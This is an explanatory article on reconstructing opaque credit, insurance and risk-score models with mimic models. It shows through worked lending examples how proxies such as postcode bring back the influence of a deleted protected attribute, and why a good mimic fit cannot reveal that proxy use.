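# Reconstructing a model's decisions from its input features, and what this reveals about proxies for protected attributes

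## What it means to reconstruct a model's decisions

Reconstructing a model's decisions means training a second model to predict the first one's outputs from information an outsider can see. Auditors do this with scoring systems whose owners don't disclose how they work, such as those used for credit scores, insurance prices and risk scores in some criminal courts.

Suppose a lender states that its model never sees an applicant's race. An auditor has the applicants' files, which list income, debts, postcode and repayment history, and the score the model gave each applicant, but not the model's code or training data. She can still fit her own model to the files and scores, then test how closely it reproduces the scores of applicants she left out of the fitting. A close match means that the files contain nearly all the information needed to predict the lender's scores. It does not tell her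 whether a feature such as postcode affects the score because it stands in for race.

We call the lender's model the *audited model* and the auditor's copy of it the *mimic model* (a surrogate or student in many papers). The auditor's records, which contain the audited model's outputs and some or all of its inputs, are the *audit data*. Decisions are *reconstructable* when a mimic model can predict them closely from the features in the audit data.

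### Training a mimic model and measuring its fit

Say the auditor has 10,000 files. She sets 2,000 aside at random and trains the mimic model on the other 8,000. Its target is the lender's score; whether the borrower later repaid plays no part. Training adjusts the mimic model until the average squared gap between the two scores is as small as it will go:

$$L = \frac{(s_1-m_1)^2 + (s_2-m_2)^2 + \dots + (s_n-m_n)^2}{n}$$

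Here $s_i$ is the lender's score for the $i$-th file, $m_i$ is the mimic model's score for it, and $n$ is the number of files. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) trains its mimic models on this quantity. The auditor then tests the mimic model on the 2,000 files she kept back. Without this test the exercise is nearly worthless, because a flexible enough model can memorise 8,000 scores, quirks included, without learning a rule that applies to new applicants.

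*Fidelity* is how closely the two models' outputs match on those unseen cases. For yes-or-no decisions the usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which the two models decide alike: if they match on 1,860 of the 2,000 applicants, it is 93%. (If the lender approves 90% of everybody, a mimic model that approves everyone already scores 90%, so the figure needs that baseline beside it.)

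For numerical scores, the root mean square error (RMSE) gives the size of a typical miss in the score's own units. Misses of 1 point and 7 points give $\sqrt{(1+49)/2} = 5$, a little above their plain average of 4, since squaring makes large misses count for more. R-squared sets the misses against the spread of the lender's scores around their average, $\bar s$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i-m_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

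An RMSE is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the scores vary. If the lender's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an RMSE of 2 gives an R-squared of 1 − 4/100, or 0.96. If the standard deviation is 3, the same RMSE gives 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56.

### Three prediction tasks

The same files can feed models with quite different targets, and people often confuse them.

| What the model predicts | What it tells the auditor |
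|---|---|
| The lender's score (mimic model) | Whether the visible features account for the scores |
| Whether the borrower defaulted (*outcome model*) | What the features reveal about real credit risk |
| The applicant's race | How much information about race the features carry |

A copy can be faithful to a model that is only moderately accurate. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write mimic models for 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. On patients from a later period, the copies reached a mean R-squared of 0.976, and computing that figure did not require knowing which patients had died. The eight original models were much less reliable at predicting what happened to the patients. Given one patient who had the bad outcome and one who did not, they ranked the two correctly about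 79% of the time. The other 24 models were versions in which the researchers had planted an error, which a faithful copy also reproduces.

Fidelity can also fall below accuracy. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, from the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik trained decision trees to imitate neural networks. On congressional voting records, the tree agreed with its network 95.9% of the time and was right 90.8% of the time. The tree for a DNA-recognition task agreed with its network 85.7% of the time but was right 87.6% of the time.

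Predicting an applicant's race uses the applicant's other features, but not the lender's scores or the defaults. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, build on the idea that trying to predict an attribute from the other features gives an estimate of how much they reveal about it. They measure the prediction's error with the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates within each group. If 90% of applicants are white, a model that always guesses "white" is right for 90% of them, but its balanced error rate is 50%, no better than a coin toss.

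Even success at all of these tasks would not show whether the lender's model uses information about race. For example, postcode might predict race well while the lender's score depends only on repayment history, which carries no information about race. The mimic model and the race model would then both fit, but the lender's model would not use the information about race in the file.

### Proxies, hidden inputs and the legal terms

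A *protected attribute* is a trait whose use in decisions is restricted by law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which governs US lending, covers traits including race, color, sex, age and national origin, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

A *proxy* is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute. The classic example, which Adler and colleagues use, is redlining, where the decision process left out race but used zip code, which is closely correlated with race in a segregated city. *Proxy use* is narrower and means that a model relies on a proxy *because of* what it reveals about the protected attribute. Zip code may also bear on the value of the house that secures the loan, so its presence in a lender's formula does not show why it is used.

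*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) sorts features into a protected set that defines who belongs to a group, a set of proxies that distinguish the group's members, and a base set independent of membership. But it is hard to name many features in a real credit file that are fully independent of race, so the base set could be very small.

*Unawareness* means training or running a model without the protected attribute among its inputs. The lender in the example has claimed only this, and its model could still rely heavily on proxies. A *hidden input* is one that the audited model uses but the audit data lacks, such as a fraud flag that the lender buys from a data broker and leaves out of the file. Hidden inputs usually lower fidelity, and they can themselves be proxies that the auditor cannot see.

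US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is deciding on the basis of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* is the use of a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that a lender could justify such a rule by a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory alternative could reasonably meet. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact from its credit rule in 2026 but kept disparate treatment, including claims about neutral criteria that lenders use as proxies. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations are challenging the change in court. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that disparate impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing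 Act and comparable state laws. Under the credit rule itself, much now depends on whether a feature acts as a proxy.

### From corn judges to credit scores

The first models of this kind copied people's judgments. In a 1917 study, Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn, as was then done to forecast crop size, and fitted a model to their ratings. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports that the model correlated closely with the experts' predictions but only weakly with the actual yield. The model also showed that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts were, so it is unknown whether the model predicted yield any worse than they did.

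By the 1960s, researchers in several fields were modelling expert judgment. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had each judged how psychotic 861 patients were from their results on a personality test. Goldberg regressed each psychologist's ratings on the test's 11 scales. For the typical psychologist, the regression's predictions correlated at .77 with the actual ratings. The typical regression's predictions correlated at .31 with the patients' recorded diagnoses, compared with .28 for the typical psychologist's ratings and .46 for a regression fitted directly to the diagnoses.

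The copies did slightly better than the people because a regression applies the same policy every time, while fatigue and distraction make people inconsistent. Even when Goldberg built the copies on about 86 profiles and tested them on the other 775, they beat the psychologists they were modeled on in 72% of comparisons. A fixed scoring formula has no such inconsistency, so when a mimic model of one fits poorly, the cause is a hidden input or a weakness in the mimic model or its training data.

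In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) used the term "actuarial model" for the outcome model, which regresses the outcome on the available cues, and "bootstrapping model" for the mimic model, which regresses the judge's predictions on those cues.

Computer scientists arrived at the same procedure for other reasons. Craven and Shavlik wanted a readable account of a neural network, while later researchers wanted a smaller model, a goal known as *model compression*. In 2006, researchers trained a single network of modest size to imitate a large collection of models, often with no loss of accuracy and with a thousandth of the parameters. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) describes the method. Researchers pass unlabelled examples through the large model, record its scores, and train the small model on those scores instead of the true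 labels, so a perfect copy would repeat the large model's mistakes. A closely related technique is called *distillation*.

Training on scores can even work better than training on the true labels. In Ba and Caruana's speech-recognition test, a shallow network trained on the true labels got 23.1% of speech sounds wrong, while one of similar size trained on the scores of a stronger group of models got 21.6% wrong. A score carries more information than a label because it shows how close the decision was. An auditor who has the lender's scores is therefore better placed to reconstruct its model than one who has only approvals and refusals.

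Mimic models entered the audit literature around 2016. Adler and colleagues mention "shadow models" that match a model's outputs in a form people can read, although their own method alters the data and measures how far the audited model's accuracy drops. Tan and colleagues trained a mimic model and an outcome model of the same transparent type on the same records, then looked for features whose effects differed between the two. An auditor can then investigate any feature to which the mimic model attaches more risk than the outcomes seem to warrant.

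### Query access and fixed records

An auditor with query access can choose the inputs she sends to the model and see the outputs. For example, she can submit the same applicant twice with only the postcode changed. An auditor who has only a fixed set of scored records will struggle to separate the effects of postcode and income if the two are correlated in those records.

Tan and colleagues designed their method for a fixed set of records. One of their cases is COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scored records through a public records request to Broward County, which used COMPAS, and those records may not include every feature used to compute the score.

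Armstrong's rough guide for reconstructing human judgments is to use at least 20 cases when the researcher can invent them, so that the features vary independently, and more than 100 when the cases are real. Copying a modern text classifier takes more. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a mimic model needed around 500 queries to imitate HateBERT, a language model adapted to detect abusive text, and roughly 500 to 750 before its estimate of the disparity between groups agreed with the real one.

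The form of the model's answer also affects the number of queries needed. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) covers audits that check whether a classifier gives two groups favourable decisions at different rates. For one classifier, the audit took an average of 2,349 queries when the auditor saw only the decisions, and 708 when she saw the logit, the raw number that the model converts into a probability. But a gap in logits only approximates the gap in decisions.

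Access to a model's internals may add less than expected, at least for this kind of audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and had auditing networks estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries and larger auditing networks improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' hidden layers did. Liu and Yang found something similar for the two neural networks whose internal weights they also examined. The mean R-squared was 0.951 with access to the weights and 0.947 with queries alone.

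But access to internals was decisive when Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A lender could do the same, so an auditor who relies on queries is trusting that the answers come from the model that scores real applicants.

Queries also help with only one of the three prediction tasks, predicting the model's decisions. An invented applicant never repays or defaults, and has no race unless the auditor assigns one. To train an outcome model, or to measure how well the files predict race, an auditor needs records of real people that include their repayment history or race. The auditor in the opening example may have such records, but she can't query the model to find out what score an applicant would have received with a different postcode.

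## Why removing a protected attribute leaves its influence

Suppose the lender in the opening example did delete the race column before training. The model still learned from the lender's past scores, which may have depended on race. The more information the other columns contain about race, the more of that dependence the model can reproduce, as a small invented example can show.

### One missing column

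In a hypothetical example, a lender scores applicants from two groups of equal size, A and B. Its old rule started everyone at 50 points, added 8 for a high income and subtracted 10 for belonging to group B. Half of each group has a high income. District D is home to 80% of group B and 20% of group A, and income is unrelated to where people live. The old rule did not use district.

The lender now trains a new model on the old scores, using income and district but not group. Consider the applicants with low incomes. Under the old rule, those in group A scored 50 and those in group B scored 40. Four in five applicants from district D belong to group B, so the average old score there is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 42. Elsewhere the proportions are reversed and the average is 48. A high income adds 8 in both places. A model that can't see group makes the smallest squared errors by predicting these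 averages:

$$\text{score} = 48 + 8\,(\text{high income}) - 6\,(\text{district D})$$

District had no weight in the old rule, but living in district D now lowers an applicant's score by 6 points. Two people with the same income and district get the same score whatever their group, but 80% of group B gets the district penalty, compared with 20% of group A. The average penalty is 4.8 points for B and 1.2 for A, so the gap between the groups has fallen from 10 points to 3.6. Some of the harm also now falls on new people. For example, a low-income applicant from group A who lives in district D used to score 50 and now scores 42.

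### Where the six points come from

Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*. Žliobaitė and Custers (2016), in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*, derive it for a model with one ordinary feature. Let $y$ be the past score, $x$ the feature, $g$ the protected attribute (1 for group B, 0 for group A) and $e$ random noise:

$$y = b_0 + b_1x + \beta g + e$$

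An analyst who leaves out $g$ and regresses $y$ on $x$ alone gets the slope $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Now substitute the first equation for $y$. The constant has no covariance with $x$, and neither does the noise, which leaves

$$\hat b_1 = b_1 + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,g)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The ratio at the end is the slope from regressing group on the feature. For a yes-or-no feature such as district, the slope is group B's share among people who have the feature minus group B's share among people who don't, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. District's original weight $b_1$ is zero and $\beta$ is −10, so its new weight is 0 + (−10 × 0.6) = −6. Income keeps its weight of 8 because it is unrelated to both group and district. If the lender put group back into the regression, district's weight would return from −6 to 0, a change called the *coefficient shift*.

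The extra term disappears only if the attribute has no weight of its own ($\beta = 0$) or the feature is uncorrelated with it.

District is an unusually simple case because all of its weight comes from the protected attribute. Most features also predict something in their own right. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) gives an invented example with 50 black and 50 white defendants, in which 80% of the black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. In a regression that includes race, having a record raises the predicted risk of missing a court date by 54.1 percentage points, and being black raises it by 33.0. Without race, having a record raises it by 70.7. The formula accounts for the difference. Black defendants are 40 of the 55 people with a record and 10 of the 45 without one, a difference in shares of about 0.505, and 0.505 × 33.0 is roughly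 16.7. Someone who saw only the 70.7 figure could not tell how much of it came from race.

### Many weak proxies

Suppose the lender adds a second feature, such as whether the applicant uses a particular phone network. Again 80% of group B and 20% of group A have it, and within each group it is independent of district. The best model without group becomes approximately

$$\text{score} = 49.4 + 8\,(\text{high income}) - 4.4\,(\text{district D}) - 4.4\,(\text{network})$$

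The gap between the groups rises to about 5.3 points, even though the weight on district falls from 6 to 4.4. Someone checking the features one at a time might therefore conclude that the gap had narrowed.

In a linear regression, deleting the group column has the same effect as keeping it and replacing each applicant's group with the best linear guess from the remaining features. The better the guess, the more of the old penalty returns. If $R^2$ is the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain, then the part of the gap that returns is

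$$\text{restored gap} = |\beta| \times R^2$$

District alone explains 36% of the variation, which gives 3.6 points, and the two features together explain about 53%.

The same formula shows what happens with features that look harmless. Suppose 60% of group B and 40% of group A have some trait. One such feature explains only 4% of the variation in group membership, and few reviewers would object to it. But a lender may have dozens. If they are independent within each group, the best linear model restores this much of the original 10 points:

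| Number of 60/40 features | Restored gap, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 8.1 |

Real features overlap more than these do, so the gap would usually grow more slowly. Still, many weak proxies can together restore much of the information the lender removed, even if none looks suspicious on its own.

After a protected attribute is removed, its information is still present in the data, spread over other columns. Computer scientists call this *redundant encoding*. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* by training classifiers to predict the attribute from the rest of the data. Given one man and one woman from Adult, a widely used dataset on incomes, the classifier could tell which was which about 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was over 99% for medical images of the chest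 and 68% for ethnicity in Folktables, a dataset on employment. Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the Iowa Law Review, expect the problem to grow as models improve and datasets get larger.

In some real systems, the effect is small. Yang and Dobbie studied 264,379 New York City cases in which black or white men were released before trial. They predicted missed court dates from age, current charge, past convictions, past missed dates and the average income of the county of arrest. With race in the regression, being black added 3.5 percentage points to the predicted risk. The other inputs together explained 8.5% of the variation in race. Multiplying the two gives about 0.3 percentage points, which is the part of the gap that the other inputs restore when race is dropped. Dropping race therefore removed more than nine-tenths of its direct contribution to the average gap.

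Yang and Dobbie call the proxy effects substantial, which seems strong for coefficients that changed so little when race was removed. A drunk-driving charge lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points with race in the regression and by 7.2 without it, and most of the other coefficients changed less. Small shifts can still matter to people near the cut-off for release. If the city released the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, black defendants would make up 63.6% of those released under the model that used race and 69.5% under the model that omitted it. Purging the proxy effects as well raised the share further. The model had only 11 inputs, and a lender with several hundred could probably guess race much better.

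### Biased labels are a separate problem

A model's *labels* are the recorded outcomes or decisions that it learns to predict. *Label bias* is systematic error in those records against one group. People often confuse it with proxies, which are inputs to the model. Deleting an input does not change the labels, so any label bias remains.

Whether the lender's old scores contain label bias depends on whether group B repays as reliably as group A, which the example doesn't specify. If the two groups repay equally reliably, the 10-point penalty was an error and the new model has learned part of it. If group B defaults more often, the penalty may have been accurate, though it could still be unlawful. The algebra is the same in both cases, and the lender can't tell from the old scores which one holds. It needs repayment records, which can also be biased, as arrest records can. Ceccon and colleagues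 note that policing tends to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against black Americans.

Proxies affect who is harmed by bad labels. Ceccon and colleagues trained classifiers without access to the protected attribute, after switching some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels in the training data to unfavourable. They then tested the classifiers on unaltered records. Their main measure was the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with a favourable true label whom the model also classifies favourably.

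On Adult, where the other columns predict gender well, the gap was 8 percentage points with the original labels. Flipping a fifth of the women's favourable labels raised it to 21 points, and flipping all of them raised it to 55. On Folktables, where the proxies are weak, the corresponding gaps were 5, 5 and 9 points.

The Folktables classifier couldn't easily distinguish the people whose labels were corrupt, so it made less favorable predictions for the advantaged group too. The lender's model would do the same if it had neither group nor district. It would predict 45, plus 8 for high income, because the 10-point penalty on half the applicants would become a 5-point penalty on everyone. Removing proxies closes the gap between groups here, but the labels are still wrong, and the error now affects scores in both groups.

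Label bias can also enter through an ordinary feature. For example, the old scoring might have taken a further 4 points from everyone in district D, regardless of group, for reasons unrelated to repayment. In a regression fitted to the old scores, those 4 points would be part of the district coefficient, even if group were included as a feature.

### Averaging the attribute out

The standard remedy for proxy effects is, counterintuitively, to give the model the protected attribute during training. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed this two-step method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* and illustrated it with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers.

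First, fit the model with the attribute included. For the lender this recovers the old rule: 50, plus 8 for high income, minus 10 for group B, and nothing for district. Because group is in the regression, district has no need to stand in for it. Second, when scoring applicants, enter the same value of the attribute for everyone, namely its population average. Half of all applicants belong to group B, so each applicant gets −10 × 0.5 = −5:

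$$\text{score} = 45 + 8\,(\text{high income})$$

The groups now have the same average score, and the average over all applicants is still 49. The lender can use the formula without knowing a new applicant's group.

Yang and Dobbie also suggest a variant that trains on white people only and applies the result to everyone. They see this as useful when a record such as criminal history is more trustworthy for white defendants than for black ones. For the lender, training on group A alone gives a score of 50, plus 8 for high income. This keeps applicants in the same order but makes each score 5 points higher.

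Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, extended the averaging idea to any kind of model, including neural networks. Write $f(x,g)$ for the best prediction given an applicant's features $x$ and group $g$. A model trained without the attribute approximates

$$\text{unawareness price} = \sum_g f(x,g)\,P(g \mid x)$$

where $P(g \mid x)$ is the probability of belonging to group $g$ given the features. The model never calculates this probability explicitly, but its predictions depend on it. The *discrimination-free price* replaces it with the group's share of the whole population:

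$$\text{discrimination-free price} = \sum_g f(x,g)\,P(g)$$

For a low-income applicant in district D, the first formula weights the scores of 40 and 50 by 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 42. The second weights them equally and gives 45.

Their worked example is a health insurer that may not price by gender. In its invented portfolio, women make more claims than men, and 85% of smokers are women, compared with 30% of non-smokers. If the insurer ignores gender, it expects 0.229 claims from each smoker and 0.176 from each non-smoker. After averaging over gender, the figures are 0.200 and 0.184. The apparent effect of smoking therefore falls from about 5.3 extra claims per 100 people to 1.6, and the rest came from gender. If most smokers had been men, ignoring gender would have understated the risk from smoking.

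After averaging, this insurer's prices covered only 110.77 of 112 expected claims. Lindholm and colleagues fix this shortfall by choosing different weights, here treating 48.3% of customers as women when the true share is 44.8%. The lender has no such shortfall because its rule adds the effects of group and income together.

The method isn't meant to equalize outcomes. In Yang and Dobbie's invented example, the mean predicted risk after averaging is still 64% for black defendants and 37% for white defendants, because a larger share of the black defendants have a criminal record and a record predicts missed court dates within each race. If biased policing produced some of those records, averaging won't correct them. Yang and Dobbie say they know of no systematic way to do so and that the only real solution is to find better-measured inputs. Averaging would also keep the lender's extra 4-point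 deduction for district D. The score would be 45, plus 8 for high income and minus 4 for district D, leaving a gap of 2.4 points between the groups.

Estimating the correction also requires data on people from both groups with similar features. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college. No data can show what a man with that degree would cost to insure. If district D contained nobody from group A, the lender would have similar difficulty separating the district's effect from the group's. The correction is therefore hardest to estimate for the strongest proxies, where it matters most.

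### What unawareness does achieve

Deleting the attribute is still useful. It cut the lender's gap by almost two-thirds, and it guarantees that two applicants who differ only in their group get the same score, which the old rule did not. It is also simple, because the lender needn't ask anybody about their race or store the answers, and an outsider with access to the list of inputs can confirm the deletion in minutes.

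Removing the protected attribute is sometimes enough. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes a portfolio where expected claims depend on only one feature, so the protected attribute adds nothing once that feature is known. A second feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the attribute, but the price that ignores the attribute still equals the discrimination-free price. In the formula, $\beta$ is zero, so the attribute has no effect for the second feature to absorb.

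Leaving out the attribute may also reduce accuracy only slightly. According to Yang and Dobbie, researchers who built a tool to predict violence by psychiatric patients reported that the versions without race were only trivially less accurate. In New York, dropping race lowered the regression's R-squared from 0.045 to 0.043. Virginia's sentencing commission found race highly predictive of reoffending but left it out, reasoning that race was "standing in" for things the commission couldn't measure, such as economic deprivation. That argument is reasonable, but the remaining inputs may then act as proxies for race.

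Unawareness also has support in American law. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) reports that most scholars have thought leaving out protected characteristics is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone chose the other variables to disadvantage a group.

### Deleting the proxies as well

If unawareness fails because of proxies, the next step is to delete the proxies too, which works perfectly in the original example. Without district, the lender's model becomes 45 plus 8 for high income, exactly what averaging produced. The typical error in predicting the old scores (the RMSE) rises from 4 points to 5, but the only accuracy lost is in reproducing the group penalty.

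Removing a proxy's influence is harder when the proxy carries other information. Take the earlier version in which living in district D itself lowers the score by 4 points, and suppose this is justified because houses there lose value, so the loans have poorer security. Averaging keeps the 4-point deduction. Deleting district gives everyone 43, plus 8 for high income, which is too high for applicants in district D and too low for the rest. The calculations would be exactly the same if the 4 points came from prejudice, so somebody has to find out why the district matters before deciding what to do with it.

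It is also hard to delete every input correlated with a protected attribute. In the New York data, Yang and Dobbie found that practically every input was correlated with race, so deleting them all would leave almost nothing to predict with. In practice, developers delete some correlates and keep others. All eight criminal justice tools they surveyed leave out race, and three also leave out some of its correlates, such as education or neighbourhood. Yet all eight use the current offence or criminal history, which are also correlated with race. Yang and Dobbie found no clear principle behind these choices.

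In an insurance example from Lindholm and colleagues, requiring prices to be statistically independent of the protected attribute also has an odd result. Only one feature predicts claims, and it has a correlation of 0.1 with the attribute among one company's customers. That company could not use the feature at all, while a competitor whose customers happened to show no correlation could use it freely.

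Finally, removing attributes makes bias harder to find. A lender with no record of applicants' group or district can't compare the groups' average scores, estimate how far its features reveal group, or apply the averaging remedy. An outside auditor with the same files has the same problem. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) cites several researchers who call for collecting demographic data to make audits possible, and others who try to manage without it. Žliobaitė and Custers conclude that developers need the sensitive data while building a model, though not afterwards, and that the law should find a way to let them use it.

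One possible compromise is to give a trusted third party a deliberately scrambled version of each customer's protected attribute. In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) show how to estimate the discrimination-free price from this scrambled data. The insurer sends its claims and a transformed version of its other data to the third party, which trains the model and returns the prices. The insurer never learns any customer's true attribute.

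## What a mimic model's fit can and cannot show

Suppose the lender keeps the model it trained without race, which starts each applicant at 48 points, adds 8 for a high income, and subtracts 6 for living in district D. How closely an auditor can reproduce the scores depends first on what her files contain.

### The best possible fit

Suppose the files record income but not district. High-income applicants score either 56 or 50, and low-income applicants either 48 or 42. In each income band, half the applicants live in district D, but the auditor can't tell which half. Her best predictions are the averages, 53 and 45, which miss every score by 3 points. The scores have a variance of 25 and her errors have a variance of 9, so no mimic model trained on income alone can have an R-squared above 1 − 9/25, or 0.64.

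The same reasoning works for any set of files. Let $S$ be the score and $X$ the features in the audit data. The prediction with the smallest squared error is $E[S \mid X]$, the average score among people with identical files. The error that remains comes from $\mathrm{Var}(S \mid X)$, the spread of scores among those people. Averaging that spread over all files gives the highest R-squared the features allow:

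$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid X)]}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

An actual mimic model, $m(X)$, will usually do worse than this. Its mean squared error has two parts:

$$E[(S-m(X))^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid X)] + E\big[(E[S \mid X]-m(X))^2\big]$$

Each miss is the difference between the score and the average score for identical files, plus the difference between that average and the mimic's prediction. Among people with identical files, the first difference averages zero and the second is constant, so their product averages zero. The average squared miss is therefore the sum of the average squares of the two differences.

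A low R-squared can therefore mean that the files lack information, or that the mimic model uses them badly. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) distinguish these cases for theories of human behaviour in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. They define a theory's *completeness* as its improvement over a naive guess, divided by the largest improvement the features allow. A leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete despite large errors, while the best model they considered for how people perceive randomness was 24% complete. For a mimic model, with the average score as the naive guess, completeness is its R-squared divided by the highest R-squared the features allow. A mimic that reaches 0.61 from income alone is about 95% complete, so a better algorithm could improve it very little.

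Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best possible fit with a lookup table that predicts the average outcome for each distinct set of feature values. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) points out that both the model's error and the irreducible error have to be estimated on held-out data. The table works well when each combination of features occurs many times, as when the only features are income band and district. Real credit files contain exact incomes and debts, so combinations rarely repeat, and the auditor must rely on the most flexible mimic she can train. That mimic's fit is only a lower bound on the best possible fit.

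### Finding the cause of a poor fit

Scores can differ between people with identical files for two reasons. Let $U$ stand for the hidden inputs. Then

$$E[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid X)] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[S \mid X,U] \mid X)\big] + E[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid X,U)]$$

The first term on the right comes from hidden inputs and the second from randomness. Suppose the auditor has no data on district, loan officers move each score up or down by a point at random, and her mimic is typically half a point away from the best prediction. The hidden input adds 9 to her mean squared error, the officers' changes add 1, and the mimic's own error adds 0.25. The total, 10.25, gives an R-squared of 0.61, but she can't identify any of these causes from the R-squared alone.

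When a mimic model fits poorly, the easiest explanation to check is that the mimic is too simple, because the auditor controls it. She can train more flexible models and see whether the fit improves. Tan and colleagues did this for the loan grades of Lending Club, an online lender, on a scale from 2 to 36. A linear mimic had an RMSE of 3.27. An additive model, which can fit a curve to each feature, reduced it to 2.60, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reduced it to 2.48. The linear model was clearly too simple, but the random forest's small gain over the additive model suggests that even more flexible models would add little.

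She can also vary the amount of training data. When Tan and colleagues added about 3,000 people to the training data for their COMPAS mimic, its RMSE fell only from 2.0 to 1.98 on a ten-point scale. Training on only 1,000 people raised it to 2.1. These small changes suggest that collecting more records of the same kind won't help much.

A change of model version is effectively a hidden input, and the date can often stand in for it. If the lender added 4 points to everyone's score halfway through the period, a mimic given income and district but no date would reach a fit of only 0.86, and adding the date would restore it to 1.00. An auditor without a list of versions can plot the mimic's errors over time and look for a jump.

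Randomness and hidden inputs can both give identical files different scores. They are harder to tell apart in a fixed set of records than with query access, which lets the auditor submit the same file twice. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, note that pricing algorithms are usually deterministic, so the same profile always gets the same price. The errors of a model fitted to those prices are then not random noise, although they can look like it. If a deterministic model gave two people with identical files different scores on the same day, it must have used something the files lack, unless someone changed a score or recorded it wrongly.

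If loan officers override one score in twenty, a good mimic should match nearly all the other scores and miss a few by a wide margin, whereas leaving out district shifts every prediction in the example by 3 points. The direct way to check for overrides is to ask the lender for the original scores.

The records may also be wrong. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) could only partly reconstruct COMPAS. Their possible explanations include flawed data, criminal-history items that officials calculated differently, and mistakes in the original inputs. An auditor can check for errors by comparing a sample of files with the source documents. If the fit is still poor after she has ruled out all of these causes, hidden inputs are the most likely explanation.

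### Why proxies do not worsen the fit

If adding race to the mimic model makes no difference, this does not show that race has no influence on the scores, even with unlimited data and a perfect mimic.

Assume that the audit data contain every input of a deterministic model, and that the protected attribute, $G$, is not one of them. Then the score is a fixed function of the file, $S = f(X)$. Two people with the same file get the same score whatever their group, so

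$$E[S \mid X,G] = f(X) = E[S \mid X]$$

The best prediction without the attribute is already exact, so adding the attribute cannot improve the best fit. The proof makes no assumption about how $X$ and $G$ are related, so it holds whether the features carry no information about race or reveal everyone's race.

More generally, adding the attribute reduces the unexplained variance by

$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[S \mid X,G] \mid X)\big]$$

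This measures how far the groups' average scores differ *among people with identical files*. A proxy such as district has the same value in identical files, so it contributes nothing to this difference.

The lender's formula shows how much this can conceal. Since 80% of applicants in district D belong to group B, compared with 20% elsewhere, the same formula can be written, without changing anyone's score, as

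$$\text{score} = 50 + 8\,(\text{high income}) - 10 \times P(\text{group B} \mid \text{district})$$

Written this way, the model deducts 10 points times the probability that the applicant belongs to group B. A mimic trained on income and district would still reach an R-squared of 1.00, and adding group as an input would not improve the fit. Another lender might arrive at the same formula purely because house prices were falling in district D, and its model would be just as easy to reconstruct.

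Tan and colleagues deliberately give their mimic models race and sex. They suggest that a lack of signal in these features is evidence about whether the audited model is biased, even if that model never received them. The proof shows that this inference fails for a model whose inputs are all visible. The mimic's race term would be flat for the lender's model, even though the lender's scores are 3.6 points lower on average for group B.

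Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, raise a related problem with *conditional statistical parity*, which requires decisions to be independent of a protected attribute among people who match on a set of legitimate features. They warn that the standard becomes superficial if the set contains too many features, and that the set should not include proxies. If the set contains all of a model's inputs, every deterministic model that leaves out the attribute meets the standard.

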